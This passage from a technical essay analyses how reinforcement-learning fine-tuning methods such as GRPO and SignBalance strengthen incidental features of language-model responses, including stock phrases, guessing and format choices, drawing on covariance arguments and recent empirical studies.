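where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In the running example this multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.6/\beta}$. A strong penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ would leave A at 77% and the phrase at about 72%. With 0.001, which Chen and colleagues give as a typical value, A takes over almost entirely and the phrase reaches 90%.

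Their experiments partly support the assumption of fixed success rates. They trained models with PPO on number puzzles, long arithmetic expressions and difficult mathematics problems, and sorted the responses into patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. To measure how well a pattern worked, they gave the models partial responses that followed it and counted how often the models then reached a correct answer. Training shifted the models towards the more successful patterns. The success rates of individual patterns barely changed in some cases, most clearly on the number puzzles, but changed more in others.

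Training also may be unable to reweight individual responses freely. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that correct responses to the same mathematics problem had much more similar gradients when they used the same solution method, so reinforcing one response also raises the probability of others that use the same method. In the running example, reinforcing successful A responses would strengthen failing A responses too, which makes it harder to remove failures while keeping both strategies. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate nearly all probability on a single strategy. Real training probably falls between the two limits, since models get better at carrying out a strategy as well as at choosing one.

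### What happens to the features of losing strategies

Training can also make a harmless phrase rarer, so a phrase's decline is not evidence that it did harm. By the same calculation, a harmless phrase that appears in 90% of B responses and 10% of A responses has a covariance of −0.12. Its frequency falls from 50% towards 10% if the strategies' success rates are fixed, or towards 26% if training can reweight every response.

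Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, observed large shifts of this kind. They pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of datasets whose solutions have recognisable formats, then trained them on school mathematics problems, mostly with PPO. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the format of TinyGSM. Within one pass through the training problems, it was writing mainly in the TinyGSM format, which was more accurate. Any harmless conventions peculiar to the OpenMathInstruct1 format would have declined with it. When Zhao and colleagues used a KL penalty ten times stronger in a similar run, some solutions in a less favoured format survived, as Chen and colleagues' formula would predict.

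But the model did not always converge on the more accurate format. After Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining mixture, the model started reinforcement learning with similar shares of the two formats, and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. But it converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its overall accuracy fell. The covariance rule does not predict this. It may have happened because ordinary gradient updates favour responses that are already common. Chen and colleagues show that, with ordinary gradients, a second-best pattern can delay learning of the best one for an extremely long time if the best one starts out rare. However, their model eventually reaches the best pattern, and its accuracy never falls.

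Zhao and colleagues also recorded a feature that looks clearly incidental. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used a mix of quotation mark styles around the descriptions at the top of its programs, and reinforcement learning made it settle on one. The choice does not affect what the program computes. Competition between formats cannot explain the change, because all of this model's pretraining data had the same format. The preferred style may have been correlated with some subtler difference between good and bad solutions, or it may have become dominant by chance.

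A carried feature also depends on the model continuing to use the strategy that carries it. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to find inputs that make a given string function return a given output. On problems like those in training, the model worked backwards through the function in 85% of its responses. On three harder sets of problems, it did so in fewer than half and otherwise tried candidate strings by brute force. A stock phrase tied to working backwards would therefore seem to have increased in frequency much more on familiar problems than on harder ones, even though the model was the same.

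### How prompts combine

A real training set contains many prompts, and the same feature can correlate with success on one prompt and failure on another. The overall change in the feature depends on how much weight each prompt receives.

A prompt influences the feature only through groups that mix successes and failures, because groups with uniform outcomes have no effect. Some training recipes, including Pang and Wang's, discard the uniform groups. If the model succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time, 66% of the prompt's groups of eight responses contain no successes. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups are uniform.

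GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out the total effect for one prompt. Applied to a feature on a prompt with success rate $s$, and for a large group, the result is

$$\text{push on } f = \sqrt{s(1-s)}\,\big[P(f \mid \text{success}) - P(f \mid \text{failure})\big].$$

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the factor in front would be $s(1-s)$ instead of its square root, and the push would equal the covariance. Both factors are largest at a success rate of 50%, but the square root falls more slowly towards 0 and 1. The division doubles the push at a 50% success rate and multiplies it by about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so prompts with rare successes or rare failures count for relatively more than they would without it.

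On any single prompt, this changes only the size of the update. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the expected GRPO update, given a group with mixed outcomes, points in the same direction as the ideal gradient for that prompt. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes the same fact through GRPO's objective, which is an increasing function of each prompt's success rate $s$. For large groups, this function is $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$.

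Across prompts, however, the weighting can reverse the direction of the change. Take a phrase that appears in half of the responses on each of two prompts:

| | Even prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the phrase | 53% | 2.5% |
| Success rate without the phrase | 47% | 7.5% |
| Covariance | +0.015 | −0.0125 |
| Expected GRPO push, groups of eight | +0.028 | −0.031 |

If the two prompts are equally common in training, the covariances average slightly above zero, so training without the division would strengthen the phrase, while GRPO would weaken it. With larger groups, the hard prompt would dominate even more, because fewer of its groups would contain only failures.

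Training on one prompt also changes the responses to others, because the same parameters produce them all. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents whose training prompts contained a superficial cue that often appeared with a particular kind of task. When cue and task matched in at least 80% of the training examples, the cue later triggered needless searches on mathematics problems. When they matched in 70% or fewer, the effect largely vanished. If needless searches did no harm, averaging covariances over prompts would give a gradual decline as the match rate fell. A threshold could arise if searching did some harm on prompts where the cue was misleading, so that its benefits outweighed the harm only when the cue was reliable enough.

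### When does guessing gain?

Guessing is a useful test of the covariance rule, because a lucky guess receives the full reward while contributing nothing that a developer wants the model to learn. Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO teaches models to guess. They divide the probability of success on a prompt into two parts:

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g,$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the right answer by reasoning and $p_g$ is the probability of hitting on it in some other way. If a model reasons its way to the answer of a four-option question 20% of the time and otherwise guesses, it succeeds 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of the time, and half of its successes are guesses. A lucky guess can receive a weight as high as 3.87 in a group of sixteen, and Wang and colleagues call the part of the weight that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage".

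One guess can receive a large weight without strengthening guessing in general. If all sixteen responses are guesses and one succeeds, the fifteen failures each receive about −0.258, for a total of −3.87, which cancels the weight on the success. Guessing as a way of answering therefore gains nothing from this group, although the particular answer that succeeded does. In the 40% example, where some responses reason their way to the answer, guessing declines. The reasoned responses all succeed by definition, while the guesses succeed 25% of the time, so the covariance between guessing and success is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.25 − 1) = −0.12.

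Wang and colleagues' decomposition guarantees this result because it counts reasoning only when it works. A fairer comparison is between guesses and all attempts to reason, including failed ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compare correct and incorrect chains of reasoning. They prove that, in large groups, the kind that leads to the right answer more often has a positive average advantage and the other kind a negative one. The same theorem applies if the two kinds are attempts to reason and guesses, so guessing gains in expectation only on prompts where it succeeds more often than attempts to reason do.

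On a four-option question with a tempting wrong answer, a weak model's reasoning might succeed only 15% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. If the model guesses half the time, the covariance between guessing and success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.025, and guessing becomes more common. Training credits guessing correctly here, since it is the better policy on that prompt. This can still harm the model in the long run, because once nearly all responses are guesses, the model rarely samples an attempt to reason, and better reasoning has little chance to replace guessing. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, where training reinforces a step only to the extent that it makes eventual success more likely and can therefore settle on a poor strategy.

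A preference for a particular answer behaves differently from random guessing, and *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the two separately. Suppose a model picks each of four options equally often. On a question whose answer is C, the covariance between choosing C and success is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. On any other question it is −0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625. If C is the answer to a quarter of the questions, the average covariance is zero. If C is the answer to 40%, the average is +0.0375, and the model will come to favour C. Developers can prevent this by shuffling the options.

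When guessing works no better than the alternatives, rewarding a guess only adds noise to the update. This noise can be large when successes are rare. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that in a group with one success, all of the update's information about success comes from a single response. The update strongly reinforces whatever features that response happened to have, and only later groups can average out the effect.

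### What SignBalance changes

Wang and colleagues' remedy, SignBalance, gives every success in a mixed group a weight of 1 and every failure a weight of $-n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of successes and failures. The weights still sum to zero.

| Successes among 16 | GRPO: success / failure | SignBalance: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +1 / −0.07 |
| 8 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
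| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +1 / −15 |

SignBalance's weights equal the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's failure rate instead of its standard deviation. So on any one prompt, SignBalance pushes guessing in the same direction as GRPO on average. But it reduces the influence of hard prompts and the noise from rare successes, and it greatly increases the influence of prompts on which the model rarely fails.

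In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 36.61% with SignBalance, 34.24% with GRPO and 36.27% with DAPO, a widely used GRPO variant. The gains over GRPO came mostly on benchmarks with few possible answers, including SAT-Math (71.88% against 65.62%) and AQuA (35.43% against 29.53%). On MATH-500, where answers are open-ended, SignBalance scored lower than GRPO (53.60% against 56.60%). With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.78% and GRPO averaged 42.80%. In a separate test on six question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with SignBalance averaged 37.80%, compared with 36.00% for Search-R1, the system they based the setup on.

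Some of these margins are small in absolute terms. The reported SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 questions and the gap was four questions. Wang and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the benchmarks themselves. But SignBalance stayed ahead for hundreds of training steps on three of the limited-answer benchmarks, so a single lucky checkpoint doesn't explain the gap.

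It is less clear that the gap has anything to do with guessing. The 0.5-billion-parameter model answered its multiple-choice questions in the evaluation, but the advantages came from MATH problems, where guessing rarely works. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of these problems as having a limited set of answers, but this includes every problem whose answer is a whole number between −100 and 100. By their estimates for each type of answer, a random guess of the right type would be correct about 1.5% of the time across the dataset. They also report that choosing uniformly among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%. That can't be right, because the most common answer, 2, is correct for only 2.69% of problems. The 20.6% appears to be the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten, and choosing among them at random would score about 2%. On most training problems, guessing would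 therefore help only if the model's reasoning almost never succeeded.

One ablation by Wang and colleagues points to weighting and noise instead. It gave every success +1 and every failure −1, which is the same as using a fixed baseline of 0.5 and doubling the result. This baseline leaves the expected direction on each prompt unchanged, yet this version also scored 71.88% on SAT-Math. Its overall average was lower, at 35.09%. They did not measure how often the trained models guessed.

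Wen and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO recipe and had another language model judge whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training onward, whereas a general drift towards guessing would have lowered it. After 180 steps, though, nearly all of the model's answers to the easier training questions were correct, but a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. The phrase that stops at 74% persists in the same way. Once nearly every response succeeds, a group has almost no failures to compare with the successes, so whatever the successful responses contain stays.

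## Does it matter whether the feature comes before or after the decisive step?

The covariance rule assigns each response one probability and one reward, so its prediction does not depend on word order. But a language model computes a probability for each token from the text before it, and training adjusts those probabilities. In the running example, the stock phrase becomes more common whether it comes before or after the choice between strategies A and B. The order determines whether training makes the phrase more likely given the text before it, or only makes that earlier text more likely.

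### The expected update to one choice of token

Let $s$ be a prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and let $V(s)$ be the probability of success if the model writes the rest. Adding a token $v$ changes this probability to $V(sv)$. The token's conditional advantage is the difference:

$$\delta(v \mid s) = V(sv) - V(s).$$

Group methods multiply the gradient of $\log \pi(v \mid s)$ by the final reward minus a baseline $b$. Averaged over everything the model might write after $v$, the final reward is $V(sv)$. Among responses that reach $s$, the expected update from this choice is therefore

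$$\sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,\big(V(sv) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(v \mid s) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,\delta(v \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(v \mid s).$$

The two sides are equal because the score function, $\nabla \log \pi(v \mid s)$, averages to zero over the options at every prefix, just as it does over whole responses. We can therefore replace $b$ with any number that is the same for every option, including $V(s)$. If every option leads to the same expected reward, every conditional advantage is zero, and so is the expected update.

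Pang and Wang prove this for GRPO with large groups, apart from the rescaling of each prompt by its standard deviation. They also show that the conditional advantages along a response add up to its final reward minus the prompt's success rate. Suppose the model chooses strategy A, writes the phrase and then succeeds. Choosing A raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, writing the phrase leaves it at 0.8, and carrying out the strategy raises it to 1. The conditional advantages are therefore 0.3, 0 and 0.2. Their sum, 0.5, is the weight that GRPO gives every token before any division by the standard deviation.

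The phrase therefore gets a weight of 0.5 in that response although its own contribution is zero. Li and colleagues call the excess "aliased credit" and treat it as noise. The derivation shows that it is noise in the strict sense of averaging to zero. Contributions from earlier tokens are fixed by the prefix, so they act like a badly chosen baseline, and contributions from later tokens average to zero whatever the model wrote at this point. A prefix that already contains strategy A is like the easy prompt discussed earlier, where the effects of positive weights on the phrase cancelled. (This requires equal weighting of tokens across responses, which division by response length can break.)

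A control experiment by Li and colleagues fits this account. They multiplied each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1, which should leave the expected direction of the update unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy across their benchmarks was 51.1% with random weights and 51.3% with ordinary GRPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 47.8% with both.

### Two orders for the running example

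Suppose the model first chooses a strategy, then writes the phrase in 90% of A responses and 10% of B responses. Each two-way choice has its own logit, an adjustable number $u$ like the one that controlled the phrase on the easy prompt. For a choice that the model reaches with probability $d(s)$, a plain gradient step changes the logit by

$$\Delta u = \eta\, d(s)\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(V_1 - V_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the first option and $V_1$ and $V_0$ are the success rates after each option. After strategy A, the model succeeds 80% of the time with or without the phrase, so the logit for the phrase after A does not move in expectation. Neither does the one after B. The strategy logit rises by 0.25 × 0.6η = 0.15η, which increases the share of A by 0.25 × 0.15η = 0.0375η. The phrase is 80 percentage points more common with A than with B, so its frequency rises by 0.8 × 0.0375η =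 0.03η.

Now suppose the phrase comes first. The model opens with it half the time, then picks A 90% of the time after the phrase and 10% of the time otherwise. The four kinds of response are as common as before, but the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 after the phrase and 0.26 without it. The phrase's logit rises by 0.25 × 0.48η = 0.12η and its frequency by 0.25 × 0.12η, which is again 0.03η.

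| First gradient step | Phrase after the strategy | Phrase before the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional advantage of the phrase | 0 | +0.24 |
| Change in the phrase's own logit | 0 after either strategy | +0.12η |
| Change in the strategy logit | +0.15η | +0.027η after the phrase, +0.027η without it |
| Gain in the phrase's frequency | 0.03η | 0.03η |
| Gain in the frequency of A | 0.0375η | 0.0264η |

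The phrase's frequency rises by the same amount in both orders because the phrase and strategy A both start at 50%. In general, the gain is the covariance of 0.12 multiplied by $a(1-a)$ when the strategy comes first and by $q(1-q)$ when the phrase comes first, where $a$ is the share of A and $q$ is the share of the phrase. A rare opening phrase would therefore rise more slowly than a phrase that follows a common strategy. Under the idealised step, which reweights whole responses, the phrase gains 0.12η in either order.

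When the phrase comes first, it receives most of the credit for the choice of strategy. In a successful response that contains the phrase and uses strategy A, the phrase contributes 0.24, choosing A after it 0.06, and carrying out the strategy 0.2. The model therefore mainly learns to write the phrase, and only slowly learns to choose A without it.

The difference grows over a long run of plain gradient steps. With a step size of 0.1 and each strategy's success rate held fixed, a phrase that follows the strategy appears in about 84% of responses after 275 steps and can never exceed 90%. A phrase that comes first appears in 90% of responses after 275 steps and 99% after about 2,250. At that point, the model still chooses A in only about a fifth of the responses that begin without the phrase, because those responses have become too rare for training to improve them much.

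Suppose that after training, a developer adds an instruction that makes the model use B but doesn't affect how it opens its responses. If the phrase comes after the strategy, its frequency drops to 10%, because training never changed how often the model writes it after B. If the phrase comes first, its frequency stays where training left it, such as 90% or 99%. Further training would not remove the phrase, because its conditional advantage is now zero and updates would neither raise nor lower its frequency on average.

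The phrase is incidental whether it comes before or after the decisive step. It is still worth reinforcing when it comes first, because inserting it there raises the success rate from 50% to 74%. Any other opening could have had the same effect if the model had tended to follow it with A.

The decisive step is the point where the model's strategy becomes settled. If an earlier token has already settled the strategy, the phrase comes after the decisive step, even if a reader can't see the strategy until several paragraphs later. But if the phrase is the first thing that varies between responses to the same prompt, it can't be the result of a hidden plan that also leads the model to choose A in only some of them. Apart from small numerical differences, the model's internal state before it samples any text is the same in every response to that prompt, so responses can diverge only through the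 tokens the model samples.

### Openings and plans as early markers

Pang and Wang looked for this point in their string-function experiment. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at various points in the response, whether it would work backwards or use brute force. For the model described earlier, the classifier beat chance from the start of the reasoning. This comparison was strict because they shuffled the method labels only among problems with the same function and from the same test set. A second model, which they had also trained on functions with one valid input, became predictable only after it analysed the function.

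A prediction at the very start of a response relies mainly on the prompt. To the extent that a prompt determines the method, all the responses in its group use the same one, so an opening phrase can't correlate with a difference in strategy. The phrase's conditional advantage would then be near zero even though it comes first. The classifier beat chance but wasn't perfect, so this probably applies to some prompts more than others.

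In other settings, most choices are often still open at the beginning of an attempt. In coding agents, according to *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), the model's uncertainty is concentrated in the early steps, because the work already done constrains later actions. A model trained only on the opening of each attempt, as scored by a judge, resolved 57.8% of validation tasks, 3.5 percentage points more than one trained on complete attempts. Training on the openings worked less well when they were scored only by the final test results. This fits the account of aliased credit, since the final result also depends on everything after the opening.

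Text placed before a solution can change how a model solves the problem. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." to the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 24.2% and that of the 7-billion-parameter version by 15.0%. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, gave the smaller model short descriptions of different reasoning strategies. These improved its results on three mathematics benchmarks, more so when they came before the question than after it. Plain numbers in the same positions rarely helped as much, which suggests the content mattered.

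In these experiments, people chose the text and put it in the prompt. A model's own opening words might have less influence, or might influence the strategy without describing it, as the stock phrase does. Xu and colleagues found an advantage to placing text before the question, but this is little evidence about whether a phrase should come before or after the decisive step, because both positions they tested precede the whole solution.

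Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, studied the planning phrases that models write for themselves, such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases, they collected sequences of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. One of their example responses begins "Alright, I have this problem to solve", and a habitual opening like this could also pass the filter, even if it never affected the outcome. Because the collection contained no failed solutions, it could not show whether a phrase was more common in successes than in failures.

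Their training curves are more informative. Early in training, the models quickly became more certain about calculations and other routine steps. The variety of planning phrases rose steadily in the Qwen models and began to rise later in a Llama model. Variety would have fallen if training had mainly strengthened one stock opening, as in the running example. But the measure covers all planning phrases together, so a single opening could still have become dominant while the phrases in the rest of the response diversified.

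A long response also contains more than one decisive step. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how a model repeatedly attends to distant parts of its context and then writes an "anchor" token that organises the reasoning that follows. A phrase may therefore come after one decision and before another, in which case its conditional advantage depends only on the decisions still to be made.

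### Where training changes the next token

The results for the two orders were derived for a model with a separate logit for every choice, which real networks do not have. Measurements of real models give evidence about where they change, but none directly estimates the conditional advantage of a stock phrase.

The most useful measurement compares the original and trained models at the same prefix. If the phrase comes after the strategy, both models write it equally often after strategy A, so the comparison shows no change at the phrase, even if the phrase has become much more common overall. If the phrase comes first, the change appears at the phrase itself.

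Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Qwen2.5-32B in *Sparse but Critical*. They took responses to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, written by versions of the model trained with DAPO and with SimpleRL, a more conservative GRPO recipe. At each position they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models' next-token distributions, which is zero when the two are identical. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The original model would thus have been about as likely to write most of the text in a trained model's responses, given the same prefix. If a phrase in one of those positions has become more common, it must be mainly because the text before it has changed.

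The average divergence was highest near the beginning of the responses, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to high-level decisions about the approach, and the later rise to the format of the answer and when to stop. Individual responses varied widely, with large changes at many points. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, also produced larger changes near the beginning, though it changed the rest of the response more than reinforcement learning did. The early peak alone is therefore weak evidence that rewards are selecting openings.

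To find out whether the changed positions mattered, Meng and colleagues let one model write and sampled from the other only where the two diverged strongly:

| Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with tokens from SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL, with tokens from the original model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
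| Original model, with tokens from DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO, with tokens from the original model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

In *Sparse but Critical*, accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were replaced, and even the first few replacements had a measurable effect. Early tokens can therefore redirect a whole response. The experiment doesn't show that they matter more than later tokens, because replacements always started from the beginning and a limited number never reached the later positions. *Sparse but Critical* also notes that many of the replaced tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. A word that seems unimportant may therefore have a conditional advantage because the model continues differently after it.

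Part of the concentration follows from the mathematics of the update, whether or not the unchanged tokens matter. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, proves that the size of a sampled token's gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. If the model writes a token 99.9% of the time, sampling it barely changes its probability, even if the solution would fail without it. Such tokens are common. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the tokens in a reasoning model's responses had an entropy below 0.01.

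Rare tokens get large gradients, but the updates still cancel on average if the token has no conditional advantage. But some rare tokens clearly matter. When the Qwen Pilot Team excluded the least likely tokens (those outside the top 95% of probability) from sampling during training, the resulting model performed substantially worse.

Wang, Yu and colleagues proposed that the uncertain tokens determine the direction of the reasoning. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "assume", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Compared with full training, training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave about the same performance in an 8-billion-parameter model and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score by 11.04 percentage points. Training on only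 the other 80% made performance markedly worse.

This shows that the high-entropy group contains most of the choices worth training, but many tokens in the group may still be incidental. A model choosing between "Alright" and "Okay" as its opening word has high entropy even if the choice makes no difference. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring conditional advantage by testing individual tokens. They took correct solutions, replaced one token with the model's second choice, let the model finish, and checked whether the answer became wrong. Their own measures of a token's influence on the answer identified the tokens that changed the outcome much better than entropy did. However, their test used a single continuation in which the model always chose the most likely next token, whereas conditional advantage averages over all the continuations the model might write.

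The two studies also differ on how much training is confined to uncertain choices. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that training mainly changed the entropy of tokens that already had high entropy, and that 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same before and after training. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also changed many choices the original model had been confident about, while SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated on uncertain ones. One cause is the limit on how much a token's probability can rise in a single update. Of two DAPO runs on a smaller model, the one with the looser limit changed more of the confident choices.

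At the positions that changed most, training usually promoted a token that the original model already considered likely. The trained model's first choice was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Training is therefore more likely to reinforce an opening that the model already uses often than one it almost never writes. But this depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) made the same kind of comparison on hard problems and found that RLRT turned tokens with an original probability below one in a thousand into the model's first choice over ten times as often as the other methods did.

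## Can a feature gain even when it is uncorrelated with success?

In the cases so far, a useless phrase gained because responses containing it succeeded more often than responses without it. A phrase can also gain without this difference. The covariance rule assumes that training can reweight each response separately, but in a real network, an update that makes one choice more likely changes parameters that other choices also depend on.

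### One parameter behind two choices

Suppose a single number $\theta$ represents a model's tendency towards careful, formal work, which affects both how often it uses strategy A and how often it writes a stock phrase. The logit of strategy A is $\theta$ and the logit of the phrase is $\kappa\theta$, where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the phrase depends on the tendency. In each response, the model samples the two choices independently of each other.

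At $\theta = 0$, strategy A and the phrase each appear in half of the responses. The phrase is equally common with A and with B, so responses succeed 50% of the time with or without it, and its covariance with reward is zero. Strategy A still succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%, so the expected reward is $J = 0.2 + 0.6a$, where $a$ is the share of A. A plain gradient step changes $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \eta \times 0.6\,a(1-a) = 0.15\eta,$$

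and the phrase's frequency $q$ by

$$\Delta q \approx q(1-q)\,\kappa\,\Delta\theta = 0.25 \times 0.15\,\kappa\eta = 0.0375\,\kappa\eta.$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the phrase gains exactly as much as strategy A does. All of this gain comes from reinforcing the choice of A, since the phrase's own tokens contribute $\kappa\,\text{Cov}(f,r) = 0$ to the update on average.

The sign of $\kappa$ can also be negative. Formal work might make a chatty phrase less likely, in which case reinforcing A makes the phrase rarer. By the time A reaches 90% of responses, $\theta$ is about 2.2, and the phrase's frequency depends on $\kappa$ as follows:

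| $\kappa$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses with the phrase | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

When the phrase spread because it appeared in responses that used strategy A, it could not become more common than it already was in those responses. Here, for any positive $\kappa$, the phrase's frequency approaches 100% as A's does, and the phrase's covariance with reward stays at zero throughout.

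The tendency $\theta$ is the simplest kind of shared disposition. It changes only when training updates the model, so it is the same in every response that the model samples between updates and can't explain differences between those responses. A search for correlations within groups would therefore miss the cause.

### Gradient overlap

In a large network, each pair of tokens has its own version of $\kappa$. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $k$, given the text before it, and let $A_k$ be the token's advantage. With $N$ tokens in the batch, a plain gradient step moves the parameters by $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k A_k g_k$. To first order, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by the inner product of this movement with $g_j$:

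$$\Delta \log \pi_j \approx \underbrace{\tfrac{\eta}{N}\,\|g_j\|^2 A_j}_{\text{self-term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k\neq j} \langle g_j,g_k\rangle\, A_k}_{\text{coupling term}}.$$

The inner product $\langle g_j, g_k\rangle$ is the gradient overlap between the two tokens. It is positive if raising one token's probability also raises the other's, and negative if it lowers the other's. The self-term always has the same sign as the token's own advantage. The coupling term sums the effects of all the other tokens in the batch, including those in responses to other prompts. In the one-parameter example, the overlap between choosing A and writing the phrase is 0.5 × 0.5κ = 0.25κ.

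Averaged over everything the model could sample, the sum becomes a covariance. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, write the change for a whole response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x'}\text{Cov}_{y'}\big[\,r(x',y'),\ K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big],$$

where $M$ is the number of prompts and $K$ is the gradient overlap between two responses. They credit the decomposition to earlier work, including Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026). In the covariance rule, the feature itself must correlate with success. Here it is the gradient overlap that must do so, and it can even when the feature doesn't.

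Li, Pandey and Chen tested the effect of sharing parameters across prompts on a transformer that multiplies single-digit numbers. The model was small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. On each of 64 problems, the grader accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The setups ranged from a different accepted wrong answer for each problem to the same one for all 64. The two accepted answers to a problem earn the same reward, so idealised training would leave their ratio unchanged. With shared parameters, training on a problem where the grader accepts a wrong answer tends to make that answer more likely on the other problems too, while training on a problem where the grader rejects it tends to make it less likely.

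At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on every problem, the share averaged 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much larger with GRPO and groups of eight, where the share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by about 66 in the second. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the share rose by only 0.2 points with each doubling of the number of problems on which the same wrong answer was rewarded, compared with 2.1 points for the shared network.

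The wrong answers earned reward, so this isn't a case of a useless feature gaining. But it shows that shared parameters can shift the balance between equally rewarded responses in either direction. The direction also depended on the learning rate. Even for the same wrong answer on different problems, 13% of the gradient overlaps were negative.

### The cancellation hypothesis

Cheng and colleagues looked for coupling in models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt and recorded the log-probability of every sampled token before and after a GRPO update. For nearly half of the tokens, the log-probability moved in the opposite direction to the token's advantage, which they call token flipping. The proportions of tokens that rose and fell were similar in successful and failed responses. If the self-term dominated, tokens would mostly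 rise in successful responses and mostly fall in failed ones. Token flipping largely disappeared when they trained only on the successful responses.

Computing every overlap across a whole network is expensive, so they approximated it with the final layer, which converts the model's internal state $h$ into a score for each possible token. In that layer, the overlap is a product of two factors:

$$\langle g_j,g_k\rangle \approx \langle h_j,h_k\rangle\,\langle e_j-\pi_j,\ e_k-\pi_k\rangle.$$

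Here $\pi_j$ is the model's predicted distribution at position $j$, and $e_j$ is a vector with a 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for every other token. For two different tokens, the second factor is usually close to zero. For two occurrences of the same token, with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, it is at least $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. This lower bound is 0.49 if the model gave the token a 30% chance in both places, but the factor is close to zero if the chance was 99%. Strong coupling should therefore mostly occur between identical tokens that the model wrote with low confidence.

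To check this, Cheng and colleagues left selected tokens out of an update and compared the result with the full update. Random tokens raised another token's probability in about 50% of cases, no better than chance. Identical tokens with low confidence did so in about 75% of cases, and the effect was weaker for tokens that met only one of those two conditions. They used plain gradient steps because Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of each gradient. The test therefore identifies which tokens are coupled but doesn't measure how large the effect is in ordinary training.

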